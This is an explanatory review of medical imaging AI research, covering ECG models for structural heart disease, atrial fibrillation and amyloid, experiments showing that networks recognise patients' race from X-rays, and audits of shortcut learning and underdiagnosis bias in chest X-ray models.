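EchoNext's overall AUC was 0.85 in the developers' own hospitals and between 0.78 and 0.80 in other health systems. Some diseases were much easier to detect than others. AJMC gives AUCs of 0.91 for a weak right ventricle and 0.90 for low EF, but only 0.78 for a leaking aortic valve and 0.77 for a thickened left ventricle. EchoNext also outscored cardiologists who read the same ECGs.

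The developers released a smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) independently tested it on 45,878 patients in Boston and found an overall AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.82 on the developers' test data. Structural disease was present in 32% of patients under 65 and 70% of those aged 80 or over, so a model could score fairly well from age alone, as with the retinal models. The AUC was lower within age groups, between 0.73 and 0.77, but still well above chance, so age explains some of the model's accuracy but not most of it.

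The model's probabilities for individual diseases were badly calibrated. On average, it gave patients a 40% probability of having a narrowed aortic valve, but only 5.1% had one. The model ranked patients fairly well, but a doctor who took the 40% literally would greatly overestimate the risk. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected the error by adjusting for how common each disease was in the training data, which required no new scans.

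### Patients already sent for a scan

Nearly all these figures come from people whose doctors had ordered an ultrasound scan. In the four-site study, 24% of patients had a history of heart failure and 18% had already had a heart attack. The most attractive use of an ECG model is to find weak hearts in people nobody suspects of having one, and those people differ from these patients in several ways.

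Fewer of them have weak hearts, so the PPV would probably be closer to the 11% in the invented screening example than to the 30.5% in the four-site study. Sensitivity and specificity might also change. Healthy people tend to have cleaner ECGs, which should reduce false alarms, but their weak hearts may be milder cases, which the device was worse at finding. Nobody can work out the net effect from hospital data.

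UK Biobank offers a partial test, because its volunteers had heart MRI scans whether or not anyone suspected disease. Hughes and colleagues ran their Stanford network on 34,280 of them, of whom only 96 had a low EF. The AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.94 at Stanford and 0.88 on hospital patients at Columbia, so the Stanford figure would have overstated the network's accuracy in a screening programme. The team's simpler models lost less accuracy across sites, so Hughes and colleagues suspect that the drop occurred because the ECG machines processed the signal differently. They doubt that the healthier population or the use of MRI explains it.

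Otabor and colleagues point out that their study cannot show whether the model would find patients whom doctors overlook, because every patient had already been referred. It can show how well the model's score would order a waiting list. If a hospital could scan only 10% of these patients, choosing those with the highest scores would find 19.1% of all structural disease, compared with 10% if patients were chosen at random. The real gain would be smaller because doctors do not choose at random. Trials are needed to find out whether doctors act on the warnings and whether patients are better off.

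### Atrial fibrillation and amyloid disease

For some conditions, an ultrasound scan cannot show whether the model was right. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. In many patients it comes and goes, so an ECG recorded between episodes shows a normal rhythm. Siontis and colleagues describe a network that Mayo researchers developed to detect the condition from these normal-rhythm ECGs, using recordings from 126,526 patients. The researchers labelled a patient positive if another ECG showed atrial fibrillation within the next 31 days. The network's AUC was 0.87, with a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%.

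This signal seems harder for people to see than the one for low EF. Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to detect atrial fibrillation from simple measurements of normal-rhythm ECGs. That attempt did far worse than neural networks. The Mayo network probably combines known warning signs, such as a thickened ventricle, with others that nobody has identified.

A heart monitor can confirm the warning by recording an episode, but failing to record one is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose a patient has brief episodes at random, once every 60 days on average. The chance that a monitor worn for *t* days records none of them is e^(−*t*/60), which is 98% for one day, 79% for two weeks and 61% for 30 days.

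The same problem affects the study's labels. Some patients counted as negative may have had episodes that no ECG caught, so some of the false positives may have been correct. Doctors still cannot treat everyone the network flags. Siontis and colleagues write that, after an unexplained stroke, blood thinners reduce further strokes in patients with documented atrial fibrillation, but bring no clinical benefit and increase bleeding in patients without it documented. A warning that the doctor can neither confirm nor rule out is a reason for longer monitoring, perhaps with an implanted recorder.

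Doctors need several tests to confirm transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle and stiffens it. On 28 August 2026, Croon and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of an ECG model intended to help doctors decide whom to test. According to OC Academy, a medical education provider, the model's specificity remained strong in patients with a thickened left ventricle or a severely narrowed aortic valve. This matters because amyloid also thickens the heart's walls, so a model that had only learned to recognise thick muscle would raise many false alarms in these patients. HCN's *AI Model Accurately Detects ATTR-CM From ECG Images* reports an AUC of nearly 0.9 for ECGi-ATTR, a model trained on ECG images from more than 11,000 patients.

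After a positive result, OC Academy recommends an ultrasound scan, tests for abnormal antibody proteins, and either a bone scan, whose radioactive tracer also collects in affected hearts, or a biopsy. The order matters because the disease is uncommon. If 1 in 200 patients had it, a model with 85% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 36 people for every case it caught. The simpler tests could rule out the disease in many of them before anyone needed a biopsy.

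## Experiments on how models recognise race in X-rays

Researchers can easily check a network's race predictions against patients' self-reported race, but finding out which features of the image reveal race is much harder. Gichoya and colleagues spent most of their 2022 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* testing possible explanations, and could not isolate a source. Researchers have since identified several clues, but each either explains only a small part of the networks' accuracy or makes a contribution that nobody has measured.

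### The images and the race labels

Gichoya and colleagues used nine image collections. Three contained chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Together these three held about 680,000 X-rays from 209,000 patients. The other six were smaller and covered chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. The share of Black patients ranged from about 5% in CheXpert to 72% in one set of CT scans.

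The team chose self-reported race as the label because they were interested in discrimination, and someone making a biased medical decision almost never knows the patient's genetic ancestry. The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other networks distinguished only Black and White patients. The team left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them inconsistently. They also left out groups too small to analyse, such as Native Americans.

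| Images | AUC on the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | |

The chest X-ray figures are for the team's main type of network, and the paper gives both figures for hand X-rays. The lowest chest X-ray score was 0.91, when networks trained in Boston or at Stanford were used to recognise Asian patients at Emory. Scores this high at hospitals not used in training make it unlikely that the networks relied on one hospital's practices, though they could still have relied on practices that many American hospitals share.

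The AUC of 0.81 for mammograms seems to reflect the limits of that particular network more than any limit in the images. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained another network on Emory mammograms. It correctly distinguished Black from White women 86.7% of the time, which implies an AUC well above 0.81.

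Radiologists' belief that they cannot do this is less well tested. Gichoya and colleagues list no experiment in which radiologists tried it.

### Weight, disease, breast density and bone

Racial groups in American hospitals differ on average in body weight, the diseases they have, and other ways that show on an X-ray. A network could infer race from such differences, much as the retinal network inferred testosterone from sex. Gichoya and colleagues checked how well each suspected factor predicted race without the image. For some factors, they also checked whether the network could still identify race among patients who were alike in that respect.

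Body-mass index (BMI) alone predicted race poorly, with an AUC of 0.55. When the team divided patients into BMI groups, the image network still achieved AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99 within them, so it does not need differences in BMI to recognise race.

Disease labels, the list of conditions recorded for each X-ray, predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61. Among X-rays labelled as having no abnormal finding, the network scored 0.95 for Black patients, 0.94 for White patients and 0.91 for Asian patients, close to its scores on the full collection. However, a network trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups had an AUC of only 0.75, a figure the paper lists but does not discuss in its main text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain the drop, but disease may also matter more than the other checks suggest.

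For mammograms, the obvious possible explanation was breast density, the proportion of dense tissue to fat. Density alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.54, and density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a model using the image. The team then combined age, sex, disease and body build in three kinds of statistical model for the Emory chest X-rays. The best of these reached 0.65, while the image networks scored above 0.95.

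It's hard to tell from two AUCs how much of the signal one factor explains, because AUCs do not add up. A rough conversion helps. Suppose that the scores in each racial group follow a bell curve of the same width, and let *d* be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Then:

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If clues are independent, their *d*² values add. An AUC of 0.65 gives a *d*² of about 0.3, and an AUC of 0.98 gives about 8.4. On this scale, which the paper does not use, the measured factors supply less than 5% of the information about race in the image.

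By the same arithmetic, a model could predict race very accurately from many weak clues. About 66 independent clues, each with an AUC of only 0.6, would together reach 0.98. Gichoya and colleagues say a combination of features could be partly responsible. If so, testing one explanation at a time would keep producing negative results like theirs.

Bone was another possible clue, because earlier studies had reported higher average bone density in Black patients. Bone appears white on X-rays, so the team capped brightness at 60% of the scale, which removed the differences among the brightest pixels. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 in CheXpert, so the models did not need bone brightness to recognise race. The result is weaker evidence about the shape of the bones, and the team could not check whether some bone remained visible.

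The other measurements were crude too. BMI combines height and weight but doesn't show where the body stores fat. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), networks that predicted race from heart MRI scans responded most strongly to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Two people with the same BMI can differ in the fat under their skin, and BMI is unrelated to image artefacts.

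### One ninth of an image

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the signal came from one part of the X-ray, such as a particular organ or a marker in the corner, by dividing each image into a three-by-three grid. Removing any one square made little difference to the network's performance. In most cases, a network that received only one square did almost as well as one that received the whole image, although some squares contained little information about race.

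Networks could also recognise race from the lungs alone or from the rest of the image alone. They did better with the rest of the image than with the lungs, and best with the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps marked as important reduced performance more, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above, so no region was essential.

Reducing the resolution had a similar effect. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of at least 160 by 160 pixels and fell at lower resolutions. The network did better than chance even at 4 by 4, when the image is just 16 grey pixels. No anatomy is recognisable at that size, but the image still shows roughly how brightness varies across the chest.

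Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* that the team "could not come anywhere close to identifying a good proxy".

### Filters that remove shapes or details

In one experiment, the team separated the broad shapes in X-rays from the fine detail. The Fourier transform, a mathematical method, describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Long (low-frequency) waves form broad shapes such as the outline of the chest, while short (high-frequency) waves form sharp edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the long waves and produces a blurred image, and a high-pass filter keeps the short ones.

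A simplified example shows what each filter discards. Take a row of six pixels that crosses from a dark area to a brighter one:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Low-pass: average with both neighbours | 100 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| High-pass: original minus low-pass | 0 | 0 | −20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The low-pass row still shows that one side is brighter, but the edge is now gradual. The high-pass row shows where the edge is, but no longer how bright either side was.

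Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR images after applying each filter at increasing strengths. With low-pass filtering, the networks still recognised race in badly blurred images, and their accuracy fell sharply only around the point where the images were very hard to make out. With high-pass filtering, they performed well long after the anatomy was no longer visible. The radiologists on the team could not tell that these images were X-rays.

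The filtering results are strong evidence that both the broad shapes and the fine detail of an X-ray contain information about race, but weaker evidence that the fine detail is something other than ordinary anatomy. A filtered image that looks uniformly grey to a radiologist could still contain faint outlines of ribs or skin folds, which a network can detect by amplifying small differences in pixel values.

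Because either half of the information is enough, Gichoya and colleagues think it may be impossible to remove race from medical images. They also warn that radiologists could not recognise errors a model made by using race. Later researchers have partly reduced the signal. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that altering images during training and testing makes race harder for networks to detect. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training a network to diagnose disease. They then measured how well race could be predicted from the network's internal values. On outside data, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the AUC to 0.566 but made diagnosis noticeably worse.

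### A smaller study with an AUC of 0.66

One earlier result conflicts with these. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether networks could learn patients' characteristics from chest X-rays. The networks learned to predict age and BMI, but their AUC for race was only 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients, according to Gichoya and colleagues. The confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79, so chance in a small sample cannot easily explain why the AUC was so far below the 0.91 or more in the other results.

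Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method was responsible. Jabbour and colleagues first trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only its final layers on their own hospital's images. This can change how the network combines the features it already extracts, but it cannot change which features the earlier layers extract.

Other studies that reused networks in this way have had mixed results. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race. Their paper *Reading Race*, an early draft of the Lancet paper, reports an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. A network trained to tell whether two X-rays came from the same patient gave 0.83. Sutariya and Petersen used the same approach with a different disease network and got 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR, close to the figure from Jabbour and colleagues.

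These scores measure how much information about race a network retains after learning another task, which can be much less than the X-ray contains. They do not measure whether the network uses that information. Gichoya and colleagues could not test their explanation for the conflict because they had no access to the smaller dataset.

### Counting pixels of each brightness

Several members of the original team later removed all shape from the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels of each X-ray had each of 255 shades of grey, then trained models on the counts alone. Rearranging an X-ray's pixels would not change its counts, so these models could not use ribs, lungs or any other shape.

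The study used 298,827 X-rays from three US academic centres and MIMIC-CXR. The best model distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77. On average, Black patients' X-rays had more pixels in a dark range that covers background, skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer in a bright range associated with bone and some organs. An X-ray superimposes everything in the beam's path, so a pixel's brightness does not identify a tissue.

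The AUC of 0.77 on the pooled data probably overstates how well brightness predicts a person's race. Models trained on MIMIC-CXR alone scored about 0.6, the same kind of model trained on everything except MIMIC-CXR scored 0.66, and the best score on any single dataset was 0.74. Pooling may have raised the score because the racial mix differed between sources, and brightness counts could well indicate the source, since hospitals process images differently. About 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images were of Black patients, compared with 40% of the others. With these proportions, a model that detected only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would have an AUC of about 0.63.

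Networks that received full images scored an AUC of 0.99 in the same study. On the *d*² scale, an AUC between 0.66 and 0.77 represents roughly 3% to 10% of the information needed for 0.99, so brightness is a real but minor clue. Burns and colleagues note that the counts still reflect body build, since a larger body fills more of the frame and absorbs more of the beam. They have not shown that the full-image networks use brightness.

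### How hospitals take and process the image

Hospitals take a standard chest X-ray with the patient standing and the beam entering from the back. For patients too ill to stand, they use a portable machine at the bed, and the beam enters from the front. If racial groups differ in how often they get each kind of X-ray, a network can learn something about race from the view. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), William Lotter found that the settings used to take and process the image influence race predictions. Sutariya and Petersen describe view position as a major contributor.

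In a Google experiment reported in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues generated altered X-rays to see which changes affected a network's race prediction. Raising the collarbones relative to the lungs made the network less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones sit higher on bedside X-rays, and Black patients are in hospital more often, so the experts who reviewed the result had expected the opposite effect. However, White patients were over-represented among the bedside X-rays in the training data, and the network may have learned that imbalance.

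Lotter also linked these settings to missed diagnoses. Earlier work had found that X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. Correcting for the differences in image settings reduced this bias without using patients' race. For example, if a model gives lower disease scores to one type of X-ray, a single threshold will miss more disease in a group that has more X-rays of that type. Setting a separate threshold for each type can narrow the gap.

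X-ray view does not seem to explain every difference in error rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models on patients from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. When it compared patients within the same hospital, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 114 models. That number fell to 102 when it also matched patients by view, and to 88 when it matched them by age too. Some of that decline may reflect smaller comparison groups. The study found few significant differences in sensitivity, so its results concern false alarms more than the missed diagnoses that Lotter examined.

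Networks may use differences in image settings to recognise race, but they evidently do well without them. Burns and colleagues ran full-image networks on X-rays from a single model of machine, with the same tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. The AUC was 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. Carestream sells that model as a mobile unit for bedside use, so the view probably varied little as well. Gichoya and colleagues had also found that networks recognised race when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital site.

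### Differences that software can put into words

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to describe in words the clues that models use to recognise race. Their system compares two sets of X-rays. One part proposes differences based on samples of 20 images per set, and another scores each proposal against the full sets. The team first trained a network to classify race, using 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then had RadDiff compare the X-rays that the network had classified as White with those it had classified as Asian, using only classifications made with more than 95% confidence.

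Many of the differences concerned medical care. The White group had more implanted ports, which deliver drugs into a large vein, and more breathing tubes ending at a particular height in the windpipe. Seven of the top ten differences for the Asian group described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs, compared with none for the White group. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction in medical images.

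The experiment shows that the two groups differ in these ways and that a network could use the differences, but this doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The team did not remove the ports and tubes to see whether accuracy fell, so nobody knows how much they contribute. The list also includes large hernias and overinflated lungs, which are medical conditions. The comparison covered only White and Asian patients, sorted by a network much less accurate than those in the 2022 paper.

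On 57 test comparisons where radiologists had confirmed the true difference, RadDiff's first answer was correct 47% of the time, and 23% of the time on the hardest ones. It can report only differences that its language models can describe, so it would probably never report a faint change in texture.

Ports and breathing tubes cannot be the main explanation. Gichoya and colleagues' network also recognised race from hand X-rays, which do not show these devices, and the devices occupy only a few squares of the three-by-three grid.

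In heart ultrasound, by contrast, ordinary differences between patient groups may explain most of a network's ability to predict race. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks at Stanford and tested them at a Los Angeles hospital, where the networks predicted race with AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers then built training sets in which, for example, 80% of White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. As the sex or age imbalance grew, the networks appeared to predict race better, with AUCs ranging from 0.53 to 0.85, because they were increasingly recognising sex or age instead.

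Patients' other diagnoses alone predicted whether they were White or non-White with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as a network trained on the Los Angeles ultrasound videos. For chest X-rays, a similar list of factors reached an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.98 for the images. The known confounders can therefore explain most of the weak ultrasound result but very little of the strong X-ray result. *AI alignment in medical imaging* still describes the exact mechanisms as unclear.

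### Race as a social category

These experiments do not show that race is a biological division of humanity. The patterns networks use may come from diet, work, illness, access to doctors or the choice of X-ray machine. Gichoya and colleagues cite research showing more genetic variation within races than between them, and Duffy and colleagues point out that racial categories have changed over time and vary by place.

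Even a clue in the body itself has several possible causes. In the Google experiment, making the skeleton stand out more raised the network's estimate that a patient was Black, which could reflect denser bone. Lang and colleagues and their panel, which included doctors and social scientists, declined to infer an innate difference because bones are also affected by living conditions, which the dataset did not record. They classed another clue, the volume of the upper lungs, as a likely confounder. Larger upper lungs can be a sign of chronic lung disease, and Black patients may be less likely to be tested for it.

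Models can also detect race in data that contain no images of the body. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that a model distinguished Black from White patients using only their vital signs, with an AUC of 0.74, and 0.78 in a group matched exactly on age. Few people would conclude from this that vital signs define race.

The networks may still have detected physical differences, since average differences between groups can be real whatever their cause. The X-ray studies were not designed to separate ancestry from circumstances. Testing the same networks in countries with different living conditions, hospital practices and racial categories would help separate the two. Gichoya and colleagues' external tests all used patients in the United States.

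## Audits of whether diagnostic models rely on shortcuts or race

A network can predict a label accurately without finding any sign of it in the patient's body, because medical images also carry traces of the machine, the clinic and the staff who took them, and any of these may predict the label. Networks can also recognise race from X-rays, so auditors want to know whether diagnostic models use it, which they cannot tell from high accuracy alone.

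### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained neural networks on the deliberately absurd task of predicting from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks made these predictions with moderate accuracy, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. The researchers, quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, wrote that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

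Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the better-than-chance predictions to patterns such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. If people near one clinic eat refried beans more often than people near another, a network that recognises the clinic will do better than chance at predicting who eats them. In a related study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn of a potential shortcut in predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays.

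Removing such cues helped only slightly, because the networks then relied on others they had not used before. They could even learn to identify the year of the X-ray. Predicting whether patients eat beans is a good test because everybody already knows that a knee X-ray doesn't show this. If the networks had predicted future heart attacks with the same accuracy, people might have mistaken the result for a discovery.

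### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

An earlier study found the same problem in a task that hospitals do care about. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH's research hospital in Maryland and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the hospital's labelling software also counted cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as possible.

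A network trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. A metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The hospital was also a strong predictor of pneumonia in this dataset. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked X-rays from the two hospitals by each hospital's pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861.

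The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from the two. It scored 0.805 on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH hospital alone, because recognising the hospital does not help when every patient comes from the same one. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, but there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

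The team then tested the explanation directly by drawing training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

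The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model performed on data from the hospitals where it was trained and the worse it performed on data from Indiana. Since nothing else about the design changed, this is strong evidence that the networks were learning to recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

### Tests that can expose a shortcut

Radiologists cannot check whether a signal they cannot see comes from diseased tissue or a metal marker, and even visible cues are easy to overlook. Zech and colleagues trained a network that separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. The researchers noticed only after going through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had black and white reversed.

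Saliency maps do not reliably show whether a model relies on a shortcut. The maps from the knee study were spurious, and *Mask of Truth* (2025) warns that a map of an eye photograph may mark the correct region even when the network uses the wrong feature within it.

Testing a model at new hospitals is a better test, but some shortcuts work there too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, because the tube is easier to see. That network would score well at any hospital that inserts tubes, but it might miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

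Researchers can also compare patients who are alike in age, disease, type of X-ray or anything else that might explain the prediction, but this accounts only for recorded differences. Another test is to remove the suspected cue and see whether accuracy drops, though a network retrained without one cue may find another, as happened with the knees. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays by covering parts of the image. Accuracy figures from the same method showed no sign of shortcuts in glaucoma detection, though the paper suggests they may be better hidden there.

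### Three claims about race

Three claims about race in medical AI each need their own evidence, although people often conflate them: that a network can learn to recognise race, that a diagnostic network encodes race, and that its diagnoses depend on race.

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on race labels and showed that the networks can recognise race in chest X-rays. A network trained to find pneumonia is not given those labels.

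Researchers, including Banerjee and colleagues, test whether such a diagnostic network still encodes race by freezing it and training a new final layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the internal values that the original layer combined into a disease score contain information about race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a new final layer's ability to predict race from a disease model's internal values does not show that the diagnosis uses that information. The original and new final layers can combine the same values in different ways. Suppose a network has two internal values, *a* and *b*, its disease score is *a* + *b*, and the new layer predicts race from *a* − *b*. A patient with values 3 and 1 and another with values 1 and 3 both get a disease score of 4, but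 their race scores are 2 and −2. The new layer can therefore distinguish the patients using a difference that does not affect their disease scores.

Learning to diagnose may not be why these networks encode race. Sutariya and Petersen point out that the diagnostic networks in that work encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. They infer that the diagnostic networks relied little, if at all, on racial shortcuts.

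To find out whether diagnoses depend on race, researchers have to change the racial information and see whether the diagnoses change. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using six networks and 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of each network's internal values that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, then retrained the final layer to detect ten findings.

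| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex and race more strongly than heart failure, yet removing information about heart failure reduced accuracy about twelve times as much as removing information about race. This makes medical sense because heart failure causes several of the findings. However, the subtraction removed only some of the racial information, and a more flexible network could still predict race from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues applied a nonlinear removal method to five of the characteristics, race and sex still contributed the least, but their contribution was above zero.

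Another approach, from *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), is to train many versions of a model that vary in how strongly they encode a patient characteristic. If error rates differ more between groups in the versions that encode the characteristic more strongly, the model may be using it as a shortcut.

### Missed disease in under-served groups

Some audits measure a network's errors on patients instead of examining its internal values. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, an NIH collection, and all three combined, a total of 707,626 X-rays from 129,819 patients. They measured underdiagnosis, or how often a network reported "no finding" for a patient whose label listed a disease. If a hospital used such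 a network to decide which X-rays doctors read first, underdiagnosed patients would wait longer.

In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with race and insurance data available, underdiagnosis was more common in Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than white women. In the NIH collection, by contrast, rates were highest in men and people over 80, although it contained very few people over 80.

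Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. If the networks had simply been less reliable for these patients, both kinds of error should have risen. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were selectively classifying these patients as healthy.

The labels complicate that conclusion. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, so they omit any disease that radiologists tended to miss in one group. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in a reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, that the audit could not distinguish a biased model from biased data. The test X-rays came from the same collections as the training X-rays and shared their errors, so a network that copied the doctors' omissions could look fair. Conversely, error rates can differ between groups without any such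 copying if a disease is more common in one group.

In MIMIC-CXR, 16% of Black patients' X-rays showed fluid around the lung, compared with 27% of White patients' X-rays. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test patients so that racial groups matched in age and disease rates, and this removed part of the gap in error rates. Sutariya and Petersen write that such gaps tend to disappear after matching, which is a stronger claim than Glocker and colleagues made.

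Another audit from the same group found that matching did not remove the gaps. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a foundation model, a large network that its developers train once and others adapt to their own tasks. The model had been trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Glocker, Jones and colleagues built disease detectors on top of it using 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 Stanford patients, and compared them with an ordinary network trained on the same Stanford X-rays.

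Researchers checked whether the main patterns in the internal values of a foundation model and an ordinary network differed between men and women and between each pair of racial groups. Ten of twelve comparisons showed a significant difference for the foundation model, compared with four for the ordinary network. The researchers then scored the detectors by sensitivity minus false-positive rate, on test patients matched for age and disease. Detectors built on the foundation model scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across groups for fluid around the lung, and 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women for "no finding". The ordinary network had smaller gaps and was more accurate overall.

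The matching makes this better evidence of a real disadvantage than the 2021 audit. The two networks also differed in design and training, so the result does not show that the stronger encoding caused the disadvantage. Hospitals could not have corrected the foundation model themselves, because the developers shared its outputs but not its weights.

Radiologists' errors also differ between demographic groups, so a gap in a model is not necessarily worse than current practice. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model trained on images paired with text against board-certified radiologists, and the model's gaps were consistently larger across five image collections.

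### Corrections that fail at another hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether encoding age, race or sex is linked to unequal errors. The team trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the settings. Models that encoded one of these characteristics more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lung, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung.

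These correlations are high, but some training settings may increase both encoding and the gap without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues also caution that a model can encode a characteristic without using it. Their results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that removing race barely affected diagnosis, but Yang's team measured gaps in error rates while Kim's measured overall accuracy.

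Some training methods are designed to close the gaps, for example by giving more weight to the group with the worst results or by penalising the network for encoding race. In Boston, where the models were trained, several of these methods narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUC. For "no finding", though, the fairer models tended to be less evenly calibrated across groups.

The improvement often did not hold at other hospitals. Models that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One model trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in men and women there. On Boston X-rays, its miss rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap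 of 3.2 points.

A hospital choosing a model developed elsewhere might do better to consider how much demographic information the model encodes. On average across 42 comparisons, the models that encoded the least had smaller gaps between demographic groups at new hospitals than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. There is less evidence for race than for age or sex, because only two of the six X-ray collections recorded race.

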